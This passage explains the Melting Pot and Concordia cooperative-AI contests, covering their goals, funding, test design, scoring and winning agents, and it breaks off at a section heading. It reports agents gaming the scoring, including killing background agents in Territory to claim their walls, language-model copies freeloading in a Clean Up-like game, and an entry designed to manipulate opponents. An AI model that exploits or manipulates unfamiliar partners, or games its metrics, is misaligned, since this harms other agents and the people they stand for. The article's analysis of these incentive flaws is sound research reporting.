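# The Cooperative AI Foundation's Melting Pot and Concordia contests

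## Why the foundation sponsored the contests, and how both tested cooperation

The Melting Pot Contest and the Concordia Contest were public competitions to build AI agents that cooperate well with agents they have never met. Melting Pot was part of the 2023 NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, and Concordia was part of the 2024 conference. Most Melting Pot entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and their agents moved around small two-dimensional game worlds. Concordia entrants wrote code around a language model, which then played a character in a text story. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored both contests, and staff from both organisations helped design and run them.

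The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity registered in England and Wales. Its stated mission is to support research to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all", and it started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. It has close ties to its co-sponsor, Google DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who chaired the foundation's trustees during both contests, is a research scientist there.

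### What the organisers meant by cooperation

In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' goals differ, but all can gain by cooperating. Suppose four housemates share a kitchen. Each wants it clean but would rather someone else did the cleaning. If they all wait, the kitchen stays dirty and everyone is worse off than if they had split the work. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024), the organisers' report on the first competition, also counts bargaining problems as mixed-motive. The housemates might all prefer any cleaning rota to none but fail to agree on one because each wants a different rota.

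Chess leaves no room for cooperation, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and a team with a single shared score has no conflict to overcome. In their report on the second contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) complain that existing benchmarks mostly use either fixed partners or fully competitive games, and so miss situations where the players' interests only partly conflict.

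The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, their working term for an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. They adapted it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition treats partners and rivals as part of the environment. The organisers considered other agents separately, so an agent has to do well with many kinds of partner as well as in many kinds of environment. They also added the condition about social welfare, without which a ruthless agent could count as very intelligent, as it could under Legg and Hutter's definition.

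Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards. They mention other measures, such as Rawlsian welfare (based on the worst-off player's reward), and say they chose the sum for simplicity. For the contest score, they equate cooperative intelligence with the average reward that a contestant's own agents earn over a set of tests. Social welfare affects the score only through the choice of tests.

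The choice of scenarios therefore matters a lot, and the organisers described it differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the page inviting entries, says that "agents must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. Trivedi and colleagues state a weaker condition. They used only scenarios in which an agent *can* reach its goals while promoting social welfare, which leaves open whether it could also reach them without promoting it. Smith and colleagues wrote the stronger condition into the Concordia protocol, under which an agent should do well if, and only if, it takes up opportunities for mutual gain.

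### Why run a contest at all

The foundation had planned from early on to award prizes and host tournaments alongside research grants. On its page for the 2023 contest, it says it sponsored the event to drive progress in the field, draw in more researchers, and build consensus on how to measure cooperation. Earlier competitions had covered bargaining, negotiation and teamwork with strangers separately, but according to Trivedi and colleagues, there was no general benchmark for comparing learning agents in mixed-motive settings across different games and partners.

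The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page repeats these aims almost word for word and does not rank them. The foundation's March 2025 recap, *Concordia Contest*, gives the primary goal as building a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The secondary goal was to get entrants to design agents that cooperate in complex scenarios, as material for a technical report. The contest could therefore have met its primary goal even if the agents turned out to be mediocre.

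A further aim, "differential progress", comes from a worry that agents could use the skills that make them better cooperators to harm others. For example, the ability to make credible commitments helps with both trade and extortion, because other people believe the commitments. A seller will not ship goods to a buyer who may never pay, but if the buyer can visibly bind itself to paying on delivery, the deal goes through and both sides gain. The same ability helps someone who threatens to burn down the seller's warehouse unless the goods come free. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the seller can often treat it as a bluff. Once the threatener can bind itself to carrying out the threat, the seller's best reply is to give in.

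The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar point about understanding other agents, which helps with cooperation but also with deception and manipulation. It therefore wants to fund work that advances cooperative skills faster than skills that are equally useful for harm. Trivedi and colleagues adopt this as the objective of the Melting Pot Contest, "to the extent that this is possible". That qualification seems fair, because contest organisers cannot tell entrants which skills to develop and can influence them mainly through what they reward.

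### Who paid for what

Each contest advertised $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants. The credits were for entrants who came from underrepresented groups or lacked resources, and the travel grants were also meant to widen access. It is harder to establish how much the sponsors actually spent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a grant of USD 134,175 for the Melting Pot contest to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the organisers. The grant supported the contest itself, including new test content for the existing Melting Pot software. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists £110,044 to MIT, which is almost certainly the same grant in sterling. It made up about 6% of the foundation's £1.8 million in grants that year and was the smallest to any institution.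 Trivedi and colleagues thank both sponsors for the prizes and credits without dividing the sum between them. Some of the $70,000 package may therefore have come out of the grant, so the two amounts cannot simply be added together.

The foundation ran Concordia itself, with no comparable grant to a university. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists £249,931 for events and £381,545 for staff, but has no separate line for the contest, and the foundation also held a summer school and a researchers' retreat that year. The one clear spending figure is the $33,000 in computing support that contestants received, which the foundation attributes to DeepMind's co-sponsorship. If that money came from the advertised credits, contestants used about two thirds of them.

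### The test, step by step

The two contests look very different on screen, but Concordia's organisers took over the test method from Melting Pot.

The organisers start with a substrate, meaning the world and rules of a game without the players. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot substrates, seven players share a river and an orchard. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone keeps the river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player has a reason to leave it to the others, like housemates who share a kitchen. In Concordia, a substrate is a social situation described in text, such as merchants haggling over a price.

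Contestants supply the focal agents, whose performance the organisers score. The organisers supply the background agents, co-players that the focal agents have not met before, and design them to behave in recognisable ways. Trivedi and colleagues, for example, describe a Clean Up background agent that cleans only while other players are cleaning. Smith and colleagues' background agents include naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators.

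A scenario is one test, made up of a substrate, a set of background agents, and a fixed number of focal and background players. In resident mode, most of the players are focal agents, with a few background agents among them. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority, and often there is only one. In Melting Pot, the organisers ranked entries by focal return, the average reward per focal agent. They could also calculate the background return, the average reward per background agent, but did not count it.

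Contestants do not know in advance how many copies of their agent will play together. This matters because, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, one agent in a large group can take too much of a shared resource without doing much harm, but many agents doing so at once can be disastrous.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a game like Clean Up each player either cleans or harvests on every turn, each cleaner makes six apples grow, and the harvesters share the apples equally. In the visitor test, one focal agent joins six background agents, three of whom always clean. If the focal agent always harvests, four harvesters share 18 apples and it gets 4.5 per turn. In the resident test, six copies of that agent play with one background agent that cleans only when others do, so nobody cleans, no apples grow, and every player gets nothing.

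An agent that takes turns, by contrast, spends half its time cleaning and half harvesting. As a visitor, it earns half as much as the freeloader. When it is the resident, three copies and the background agent clean at any moment while three other copies share 24 apples. Each copy harvests half the time, so it averages 4 apples per turn.

| Focal agent's policy | Visitor test | Resident test | Average of the two |
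|---|---|---|---|
| Always harvest | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Clean and harvest by turns | 2.25 | 4 | about 3.1 |

Testing in both modes can therefore identify a freeloader that a visitor test alone would rank first, but this depends on the mix of tests. With two visitor tests for every resident test in this made-up game, the freeloader averages 3.0 and the turn-taker about 2.8, so the freeloader wins again.

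Smith and colleagues ground the two modes in evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a way of behaving survives when a few newcomers behave differently. A resident test checks whether the focal agents' cooperation can withstand uncooperative newcomers, or whether it stays stable when the newcomers are cooperative. A visitor test among cooperative background agents checks whether a newcomer can work out the local customs and fit in, even if its own way of cooperating is different.

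The last step is to keep some tests back. Contestants got practice scenarios during development, and the organisers scored the final entries on scenarios contestants had not seen. Machine-learning researchers likewise train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. Without this separation, a contestant could study the background agents and write a policy that exploits their behaviour. Smith and colleagues call the arrangement a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, because contestants must design an agent without knowing what situation it will face or which other agents it will meet.

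The held-out tests were only partly new to contestants. In Melting Pot, contestants trained on the same four substrates that the organisers used for scoring, so only the co-players were new. Trivedi and colleagues also built the held-out scenarios from the same classes as the practice ones, to keep the two sets similar. Concordia's organisers varied the time, place and number of players as well as the co-players, but only within five basic situations that contestants already knew. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can handle new partners in a familiar kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems.

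### The foundation's verdict, and what it has funded since

The Cooperative AI Foundation has been modest in its claims. In 2023 it tracked success mainly by whether it had completed an activity, and it marked the Melting Pot Contest "Complete" on that basis. It published its first impact report in March 2025. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025), the foundation's associate director for research and grants, called the Concordia Contest successful and cited 197 participants and 878 submissions. Tilli's highlights cover only 2024, so they do not include Melting Pot. Tilli also cautioned that the foundation's work typically takes years to show measurable effects.

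The participation figures are weak evidence that the contest met its goal of building a community. The figure of 878 refers to submission attempts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Tilli reported that 74% of summer school attendees felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field, but the only data for the contest are these participation figures, which do not show how many entrants kept working on cooperation afterwards.

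Since the Concordia Contest, the foundation has continued to make research grants, including at least four in 2025 by its own account, and in February 2026 it announced a new group of PhD fellows. In June 2026 it opened a funding call for up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists realistic test environments for interacting agents as one of four priorities, with awards due in autumn 2026.

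The foundation does not appear to have run or announced another contest since Concordia, and its *Blog* lists none up to September 2026. The closest item there is a July 2026 guest post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Oesterheld observes that when contestants are ranked against the same opponents they play, one can gain by hurting a rival, even if its own score also falls. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, so that each agent plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own.

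## The 2023 Melting Pot Contest

Entrants had eleven weeks, from 31 August to 18 November 2023, to build agents for four games. They could train the agents by any method or not train them at all. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its agents' behaviour by hand instead of training them.

### The four games

Trivedi and colleagues chose the four games from the 50 or so in the Melting Pot suite, looking for solvable problems that call for different kinds of cooperation. All four are grid worlds in which a player sees only an 11-by-11 patch of squares, mostly in front of it, and cannot send messages. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on the suite, gives the full rules.

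In Clean Up, the seven-player game with the river and the orchard, each apple is worth 1 point. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Cleaning works only at short range, so a player has to leave the orchard to do it. Players can also fire a beam that knocks another player out of the game for 50 steps (ticks of the game's clock).

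In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants, which starts with equal numbers of red, green and blue. Berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour, so they ripen three times as fast in a single-colour field as in an even mix. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour, but like cleaning the river, this earns no reward. They earn reward only by eating berries. Half the players normally earn 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half earn 2 for green, so the two groups disagree about which colour to plant. Agreeing on one colour would still benefit both groups. A player who prefers green and eats whatever ripens averages about 1.3 per berry in an even mix and 1 in an all-red field, but the all-red field produces three times as many berries.

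Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena has eight players, who walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperating, and red tokens, which stand for defecting. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive a reward that depends on the tokens they are carrying. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. A player carrying both kinds of token gets a mixture of these rewards. In any single encounter, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, but a group of cooperators earns three times as much as a group of defectors.

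In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls painted in their own colour. Two hits from a beam permanently remove a wall or a player, and others can then claim the removed player's walls. If all the players stay in their own rooms, they all earn a steady reward. A player that breaks into the next room may earn more but leaves its own room undefended, and one invasion can set off others.

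### Clean Up with different company

How much cleaning an agent should do in Clean Up depends on who else is playing. One public scenario puts four focal agents with three free riders, which eat apples and never clean. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning and then lose some apples to the free riders. If they refuse to clean because the others won't, the apples soon stop growing and everyone loses. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four clean at the same time, so that more apples grow than three free riders can eat before the cleaners get back.

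Another scenario has six focal agents and one reciprocator, a background agent that cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. Two focal agents therefore have to start cleaning before it joins in. Apples grow fastest with two cleaners, so one focal agent can then go back to eating while the other keeps cleaning the river with the reciprocator.

In one scenario, cleaning is a mistake. Three focal agents visit four altruists, which clean most of the time regardless of what the others do. The river needs no more cleaners, so the focal agents do best for themselves, and for the group's total reward, by eating.

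Agapiou and colleagues had tested several standard learning methods in Clean Up, and only the agents trained on the group's average reward, rather than their own, did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

### How the organisers built the background agents

The background agents were trained with reinforcement learning. Their designers could reward them directly for events inside the game, such as cleaning a square of river, while contestants' agents had to work from the image and the final reward. For more complex characters, the designers trained one network to carry out several simple behaviours, then wrote a short script of if-then rules to switch between them. Trivedi and colleagues call this the "puppet" method and used it to make the reciprocator in Clean Up. They then watched each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes (complete plays of a game) and rejected any that did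 not behave as intended.

### The score

Suppose a scenario has N players, of which m are focal. Let cᵢ be 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a background agent, and let E[Rᵢ] be the reward that player i earns in an average episode. In slightly simplified notation, the focal return (the average reward per focal agent) is

R̄ = (1/m) × (c₁E[R₁] + c₂E[R₂] + … + c_N E[R_N])

Background agents' rewards don't count, because their c is 0. A focal agent therefore gains as much by eating an apple that a background agent was about to eat as by making an extra apple grow and eating that.

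Raw returns differ a lot between games, so the organisers put them on a common scale, using the worst and best baselines from *Melting Pot 2.0*:

score = (R̄ − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

If the worst baseline earned 10 per agent and the best earned 60 (invented numbers), an entry that averaged 75 would score (75 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 1.3. A score above 1.0 beats the best published baseline, and a score below 0 is worse than the worst one.

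Scoring above 1.0 is often hard because the baselines included "exploiters", agents that Agapiou and colleagues had trained on the test scenario itself. But in some scenarios, including the one with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues warn that normalised scores can look artificially high in such cases.

According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, a team's final score was the average of its average scores in the four games. Scenario scores had no upper limit, so a team could make up for a very bad game with a very good one.

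### From 73 teams to 23

The contest had three phases. In the first two, teams could submit new agents twice a day. In the last, they chose up to three of their existing submissions, and the best of these counted.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
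| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The 12 practice scenarios were among the 51 in the final test, so for ten days teams could see how they scored on nearly a quarter of that test and adjust their agents. They could not see the scenarios or the background agents' code. The final ranking looks reliable. The teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarters of the results, though the gaps became much smaller.

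Trivedi and colleagues report "over 600 participants across 100+ teams", while the Cooperative AI Foundation lists "672 submissions from 117 teams". The 600 are people and the 672 are entries, and 117 teams is consistent with "100+". However, the development phase had only 73 teams. Even if all 23 teams in the practice phase were different ones, the total would be only 96. The rest may have signed up without submitting a working agent, but neither source explains the gap. About a fifth of the 117 teams reached the final evaluation.

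### The winning entry

Marlshmallows wrote separate rules for each game, which the team describes in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. In Clean Up, its agents start by walking to the west wall and lining up side by side. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line harvest apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that has not reached the wall by step 35 becomes an extra cleaner.

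A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it has been in the water and seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one of the two main cleaners, three for the other). A cleaner in the orchard goes back to cleaning once it has seen no apples for three steps.

The rules work with many kinds of partner because the two cleaners have different thresholds. In the scenario with three free riders, nobody else enters the river, so neither cleaner sees two other players there, and both keep going until the water is clean. When a reciprocator joins the cleaners, each can see two others. The one with the lower threshold leaves and the other stays, as Agapiou and colleagues recommend. Among four altruists, both cleaners can see at least three others, so both leave to eat. With equal thresholds, the two cleaners would have tended to leave together when the reciprocator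 arrived.

The team's rules for the prisoner's dilemma were much cruder. Its agents defect by collecting red tokens, and pick up green ones only when they can see no red. In scenarios where most players are copies of the same agent, they therefore mostly get the low reward for mutual defection. The winning entry did badly in this game and was the weakest at it of the eight entries the organisers compared statistically.

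Another leading team, monkey_king, also used hand-written rules. Its agents identified what was on each square by the colour of particular pixels. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tried to cooperate and switched to defecting only after other players repeatedly defected against them.

### The entries that learned

Three other leading teams trained their agents, each in a different way. Team rookie used value decomposition, which trains the agents as a team on the sum of their individual rewards. The method learns a value for each agent's actions so that the values add up to the team's total, which helps to show how much each agent contributed. The team combined this with preset strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it assigned each agent to cooperate or defect, and barred the defectors from starting encounters so that they would not attack their own side. The team also mixed up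 red and blue in its code for Allelopathic Harvest, found the mistake on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for useful intermediate steps. This helps in Clean Up because an agent that cleans the river may wait a long time for an apple and may never connect the apple to the cleaning. The team's program recorded who had cleaned in the last ten steps, and whenever any agent ate an apple, it rewarded the recent cleaners. An agent that fired the cleaning beam at random gained little, so it had to learn where cleaning helped. In Territory, the team gave its agents a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player.

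MeltingTeam used actor-critic training, where one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow. The actor learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. The team added PopArt, which rescales rewards automatically, so that the same settings could work in games with very different reward sizes. In Clean Up, the team trained each agent on the group's average reward plus a bonus for cleaning, which was kept smaller than the reward for an apple. The team also tried training against the organisers' public background agents, but left this out of its final entry because it slowed training and did not help much.

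Trivedi and colleagues credit the success of the hand-written rules mainly to how easily a team could improve them. Developers could watch an agent play, spot what it was doing wrong and change the rule responsible. The games were also simple enough for a person to understand, and the organisers think trained agents might have done better if the games had been more complicated. That is plausible, but the contest did not test it. The learning teams also had practical problems that had little to do with their methods, such as rookie's colour mix-up and the ideas that MeltingTeam dropped for lack of time.

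### Later results

In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues wrote that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem" and that scores could be much higher in most scenarios. Training methods have improved since then. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) presents a method that reaches 100% on Clean Up, compared with 86.2% for MAPPO, a standard method. However, the scale appears to run from the worst method in the comparison to the best, so 100% means only that the method scored highest of those compared.

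In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write rules in code, like those Marlshmallows wrote by hand, to control the players in a version of Clean Up.

More capable agents can still fall into the same dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts five copies of a language model into a similar game and has them write notes between trials. In one trial with copies of GPT-6 Luna, one agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate none. A copy of GPT-6 Sol wrote that it had gone from 12 apples to 44 by harvesting while others cleaned. These examples describe individual agents, not average results. None of the three papers gives scores on the contest's own scale, so it is unclear how far current systems would beat the 2023 entries.

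### What high scores concealed

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often had low background returns. Their agents did well for themselves and for each other but failed to cooperate with the unfamiliar background agents, and this problem was worse among entries with hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others.

In one of the organisers' videos of Territory, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. This raises the focal agents' score because a dead player's walls become free to claim and the contest does not count its lost reward. Under the winning team's rules for this game, agents likewise tried to get any background player they could reach within range of their beam.

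It is less clear that the killing reduced social welfare (the players' total reward). Some public Territory scenarios include a background agent that does nothing and earns nothing. Killing that agent doesn't reduce the group's reward, and the survivors can use its walls. If the victim was an active player, the total reward may have fallen.

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not anticipated that people would write rules to exploit it. Training and written rules were not always separate, however. Team rookie trained its agents but also gave them a preset routine for telling copies of themselves from strangers in Territory.

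They also concluded that ranking teams on their scores in each game would have stopped anyone from winning by doing well in just a few. They suspected that the final scenarios were more like the public ones than they had intended, and recommended more variety. That similarity would help explain why the hand-written rules did so well, since their developers had been able to tune them on the public scenarios.

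Finally, they think that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. Agapiou and colleagues, who included four of the contest's organisers, had already proposed background return as a secondary measure in 2022, because harm to the background agents might indicate how trained agents would affect people. They made focal return the main measure for the whole suite partly because some of its games are zero-sum, so the players' total reward is always zero and therefore uninformative. None of the four contest games is zero-sum, so that reason did not apply to the contest.

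## The 2024 Concordia Contest

Melting Pot players chose from a short list of moves, such as stepping left or firing a beam. In the Concordia Contest, agents could attempt anything they could describe in English, so the contest needed a way to determine the result of each attempt.

### How a game runs

Concordia is an open-source library for building simulations in which language models play characters. Its creators, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, took the idea from tabletop role-playing games like Dungeons and Dragons (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). In those games, a person called the Game Master narrates the world and decides the outcome of what the other players try to do. In Concordia, the Game Master is a program built around a language model.

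On each turn, the Game Master sends each agent an observation describing what its character can see and hear. The agent replies with what the character tries to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The Game Master then decides whether the attempt succeeds, writes a statement of what happened, and updates the characters' observations. It also settles conflicts, for example when two characters reach for the same object.

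A language model narrating freely might lose track of how much money each character has. A simulation's designer can therefore choose "grounded variables" that the Game Master must record and check. If a character with three coins tries to pay five, the Game Master can reject the action. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version in which designers assemble the Game Master from parts. Some parts are ordinary code and others call the language model, so designers can choose how much the model may improvise.

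In the contest, another program based on a language model scored the outcome of each game, using different criteria in each setting.

An agent's memory can grow too long to give to the model on every turn, so Concordia agents store their experiences and retrieve the relevant ones. Separate components then each produce a short text, for instance about the character's plans or finances, and the model receives these texts together before choosing an action. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues suggest building agents around three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation?

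Each character in the contest had its own memories, personality and social position, and contestants designed their agents without knowing what these would be. The same code might have to play a fruit merchant in one test and a village elder in the next.

### One model for every entry

Contestants submitted only a scaffold, the code around a language model that manages its memory, prompts and calculations. In the official evaluation, every scaffold ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

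π = LLM(f(o))

Here o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffold that turns the observation into a prompt, and LLM is the shared model that answers it. Contestants could change f but not the model.

The organisers required every team to use the same model, Gemma 2. This prevented a rich team from winning by paying for a better model, and it let the organisers separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. They also had to keep the cost of the evaluation down, so they compared Gemma 2 with models from the Llama and Mistral families and picked it for its performance at the price. They limited how often an agent could call the model on each turn and how much text it could send and receive, and they banned outside tools and databases.

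The results therefore show how well each scaffold worked with one small model from 2024. A scaffold that helps a weak model by repeating its goal in the prompt may not help a stronger one, so the same entries might rank differently on a newer model.

### The five settings

Before the contest began, the organisers labelled the settings with the skills they expected them to demand.

| Setting | What the characters do | Skill labels |
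|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub. Each has a favourite but wants company, and a pub may close unexpectedly. | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit. | negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | The elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, which influential villagers also have to support. | negotiation, persuasion |
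| Labour collective action | Workers facing wage cuts decide whether to strike. | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then choose their moves in a series of short games. | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

The reality show uses three classic games that call for different behaviour. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which Melting Pot also used. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst result is that neither does. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if a hunter trusts the other to join in.

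### The strike, worked through

In the labour setting, the boss raises wages if enough workers strike. All workers get the raise, but those who strike lose pay in the meantime. Smith and colleagues do not give the payoffs, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose five workers each earn 2 coins a day after a wage cut, and five working days remain. If at least four of them strike on the first day, the boss gives in and pays everyone 5 coins a day from the second day on. If fewer strike, the strike collapses and everyone goes back to work at 2 coins. One worker's earnings over the five days then depend on what the other four do on the first day:

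| Other workers on strike | If this worker strikes | If this worker works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 |

If two or fewer of the other workers strike, a worker who joins them loses a day's pay and nobody gets the raise. If exactly three others strike, the worker's choice decides the result, and the worker doubles their earnings by striking. If all four others strike, the raise comes regardless, and the worker earns most by staying at work.

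Suppose two workers have already decided to strike and two more are wavering. If only one of them joins, that worker ends up with 8 coins instead of 10, but if both join, they get 20 each. Persuasion matters because each needs to believe that the other will keep a promise to strike.

Once four workers have committed to striking, the fifth can earn 22 by free riding. But if two of the five try this, only three strike and the workers get no raise. The contest's version runs over several days, so workers can see who broke a promise and put pressure on that person. The label "discouraging antisocial behaviour" refers to this pressure. The characters also include a boss and a labour organiser.

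An agent that always strikes would do well in a resident test with four copies of itself, since they could win the raise without help. As a lone visitor among four workers who never strike, it would lose a day's pay for nothing. To do well in both, it would have to learn from the conversation whether the others intended to strike.

### From 878 submissions to one winner

The contest drew 197 people, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety research group, ran a hackathon the weekend of 6 September 2024 to introduce people to the software. The development phase lasted from mid-September to mid-November. It ended about two weeks later than planned in *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. Teams could submit one agent a day and received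 an automated score.

The final evaluation had two stages. In the first, the organisers ran all 25 entries and a baseline called the rational agent in held-out scenarios with background agents. In the second, the top five entries and the rational agent played with one another. Smith and colleagues sometimes give the number of finalists as five and sometimes as six, but their results tables list these six agents.

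Random differences between games made raw scores hard to compare, so the organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. On the standard scale, the gap between two ratings gives the higher-rated player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The expected score is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.64 with a 100-point lead.

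| Agent | First stage | Final | Both stages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1546 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 | 1526 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 | 1524 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 1486 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 1443 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 1475 |

The top five were almost level after the first stage. The leader, in2ai_megamind, had 1588, and taehun_cgcal was fourth with 1564. That gap gives in2ai_megamind an expected score of only about 53% against taehun_cgcal.

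The final separated them more clearly. taehun_cgcal won, and its 128-point lead over in2ai_megamind corresponds to an expected score of about 68%. in2ai_megamind came last, below the baseline. Part of its drop from 1588 to 1433 comes from the scale, because ratings in each stage average 1500 and the final had stronger players. But it also fell from 111 points above the rational agent in the first stage to 26 points below it in the final, which a change in the average cannot explain.

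in2ai_megamind's scaffold chose from several "expert" personalities, looking for the one best suited to countering the other players. Perhaps those personalities worked better against the organisers' characters than against other strong entries. Smith and colleagues do not explain the fall, and they publish the Elo ratings without margins of error, so it could also be partly luck.

### How the winning agents worked

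Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, built the winning agent. According to *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, a notice from Cha's research group, AIML-K, the agent considers its expected reward and the common ground between the agents before it acts.

Haggling shows why an agent might need both. The common ground is the range of prices that leaves both buyer and seller better off, and an agent that only tries to agree can end up with a price outside it. In one game, another team's agent played an apple seller who claimed to have paid two coins for each apple, asked for one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. If the claim was true, the seller was offering to lose three quarters of a coin on every apple. An agent that also tracks its own profit should notice this.

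Avinaash Anand K, an independent entrant, came second with fluffyagent_v16, which works in three stages. It first builds a structured description of the world and the other agents from its limited observations. It then prompts the model to reason like a trusted adviser, drawing on game theory and on the idea that people make decisions with limited time and information. A final component combines the description and the reasoning to choose an action.

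Hyeonggeun Yun of Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer created the third-placed agent, hgyun_loss_aversion. Yun based it on loss aversion, the finding in behavioural economics that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The agent gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. It is meant to take risks when it faces a loss and avoid them when it stands to gain.

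It is hard to say which of these ideas made the difference. Another entry with "loss aversion" in its name finished the first stage just below the rational agent. Concordia is well suited to testing this because, as Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, researchers can replace one component of an agent and leave the rest unchanged. Smith and colleagues do not report such a test on the winners.

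The designers of one entry, peace_agent, described a strategy of manipulating opponents by repeating their stated actions back to them in altered form. They called the contest a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed its settings to offer mutual gains.

### Average scores and difficult skills

To compare scores across scenarios, Smith and colleagues put them on a scale from 0, the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The average was 0.426, which cannot be compared with Melting Pot scores because those were scaled to published baselines. Results varied a lot by scenario, with an average of nearly 0.9 in one and below 0.5 in most.

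Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each skill label affected the scores. Five labels each lowered an agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following, and discouraging antisocial behaviour. These effects are large relative to the average score, which was about 43% of the maximum. Smith and colleagues see them as a sign that the scenarios test the intended skills, since agents did worse where the organisers expected cooperation to be difficult.

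The effects of individual labels are less certain, because there were only 14 held-out scenarios and the labels overlap heavily with the settings. In the organisers' list, coordination appears only in the pub setting, and convention following only in the reality show. Agents may have been bad at coordination, or something else about choosing a pub may have confused them. Persuasion appears in every setting except haggling, so its estimated effect may partly reflect haggling being easier.

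### Fifteen entries or five

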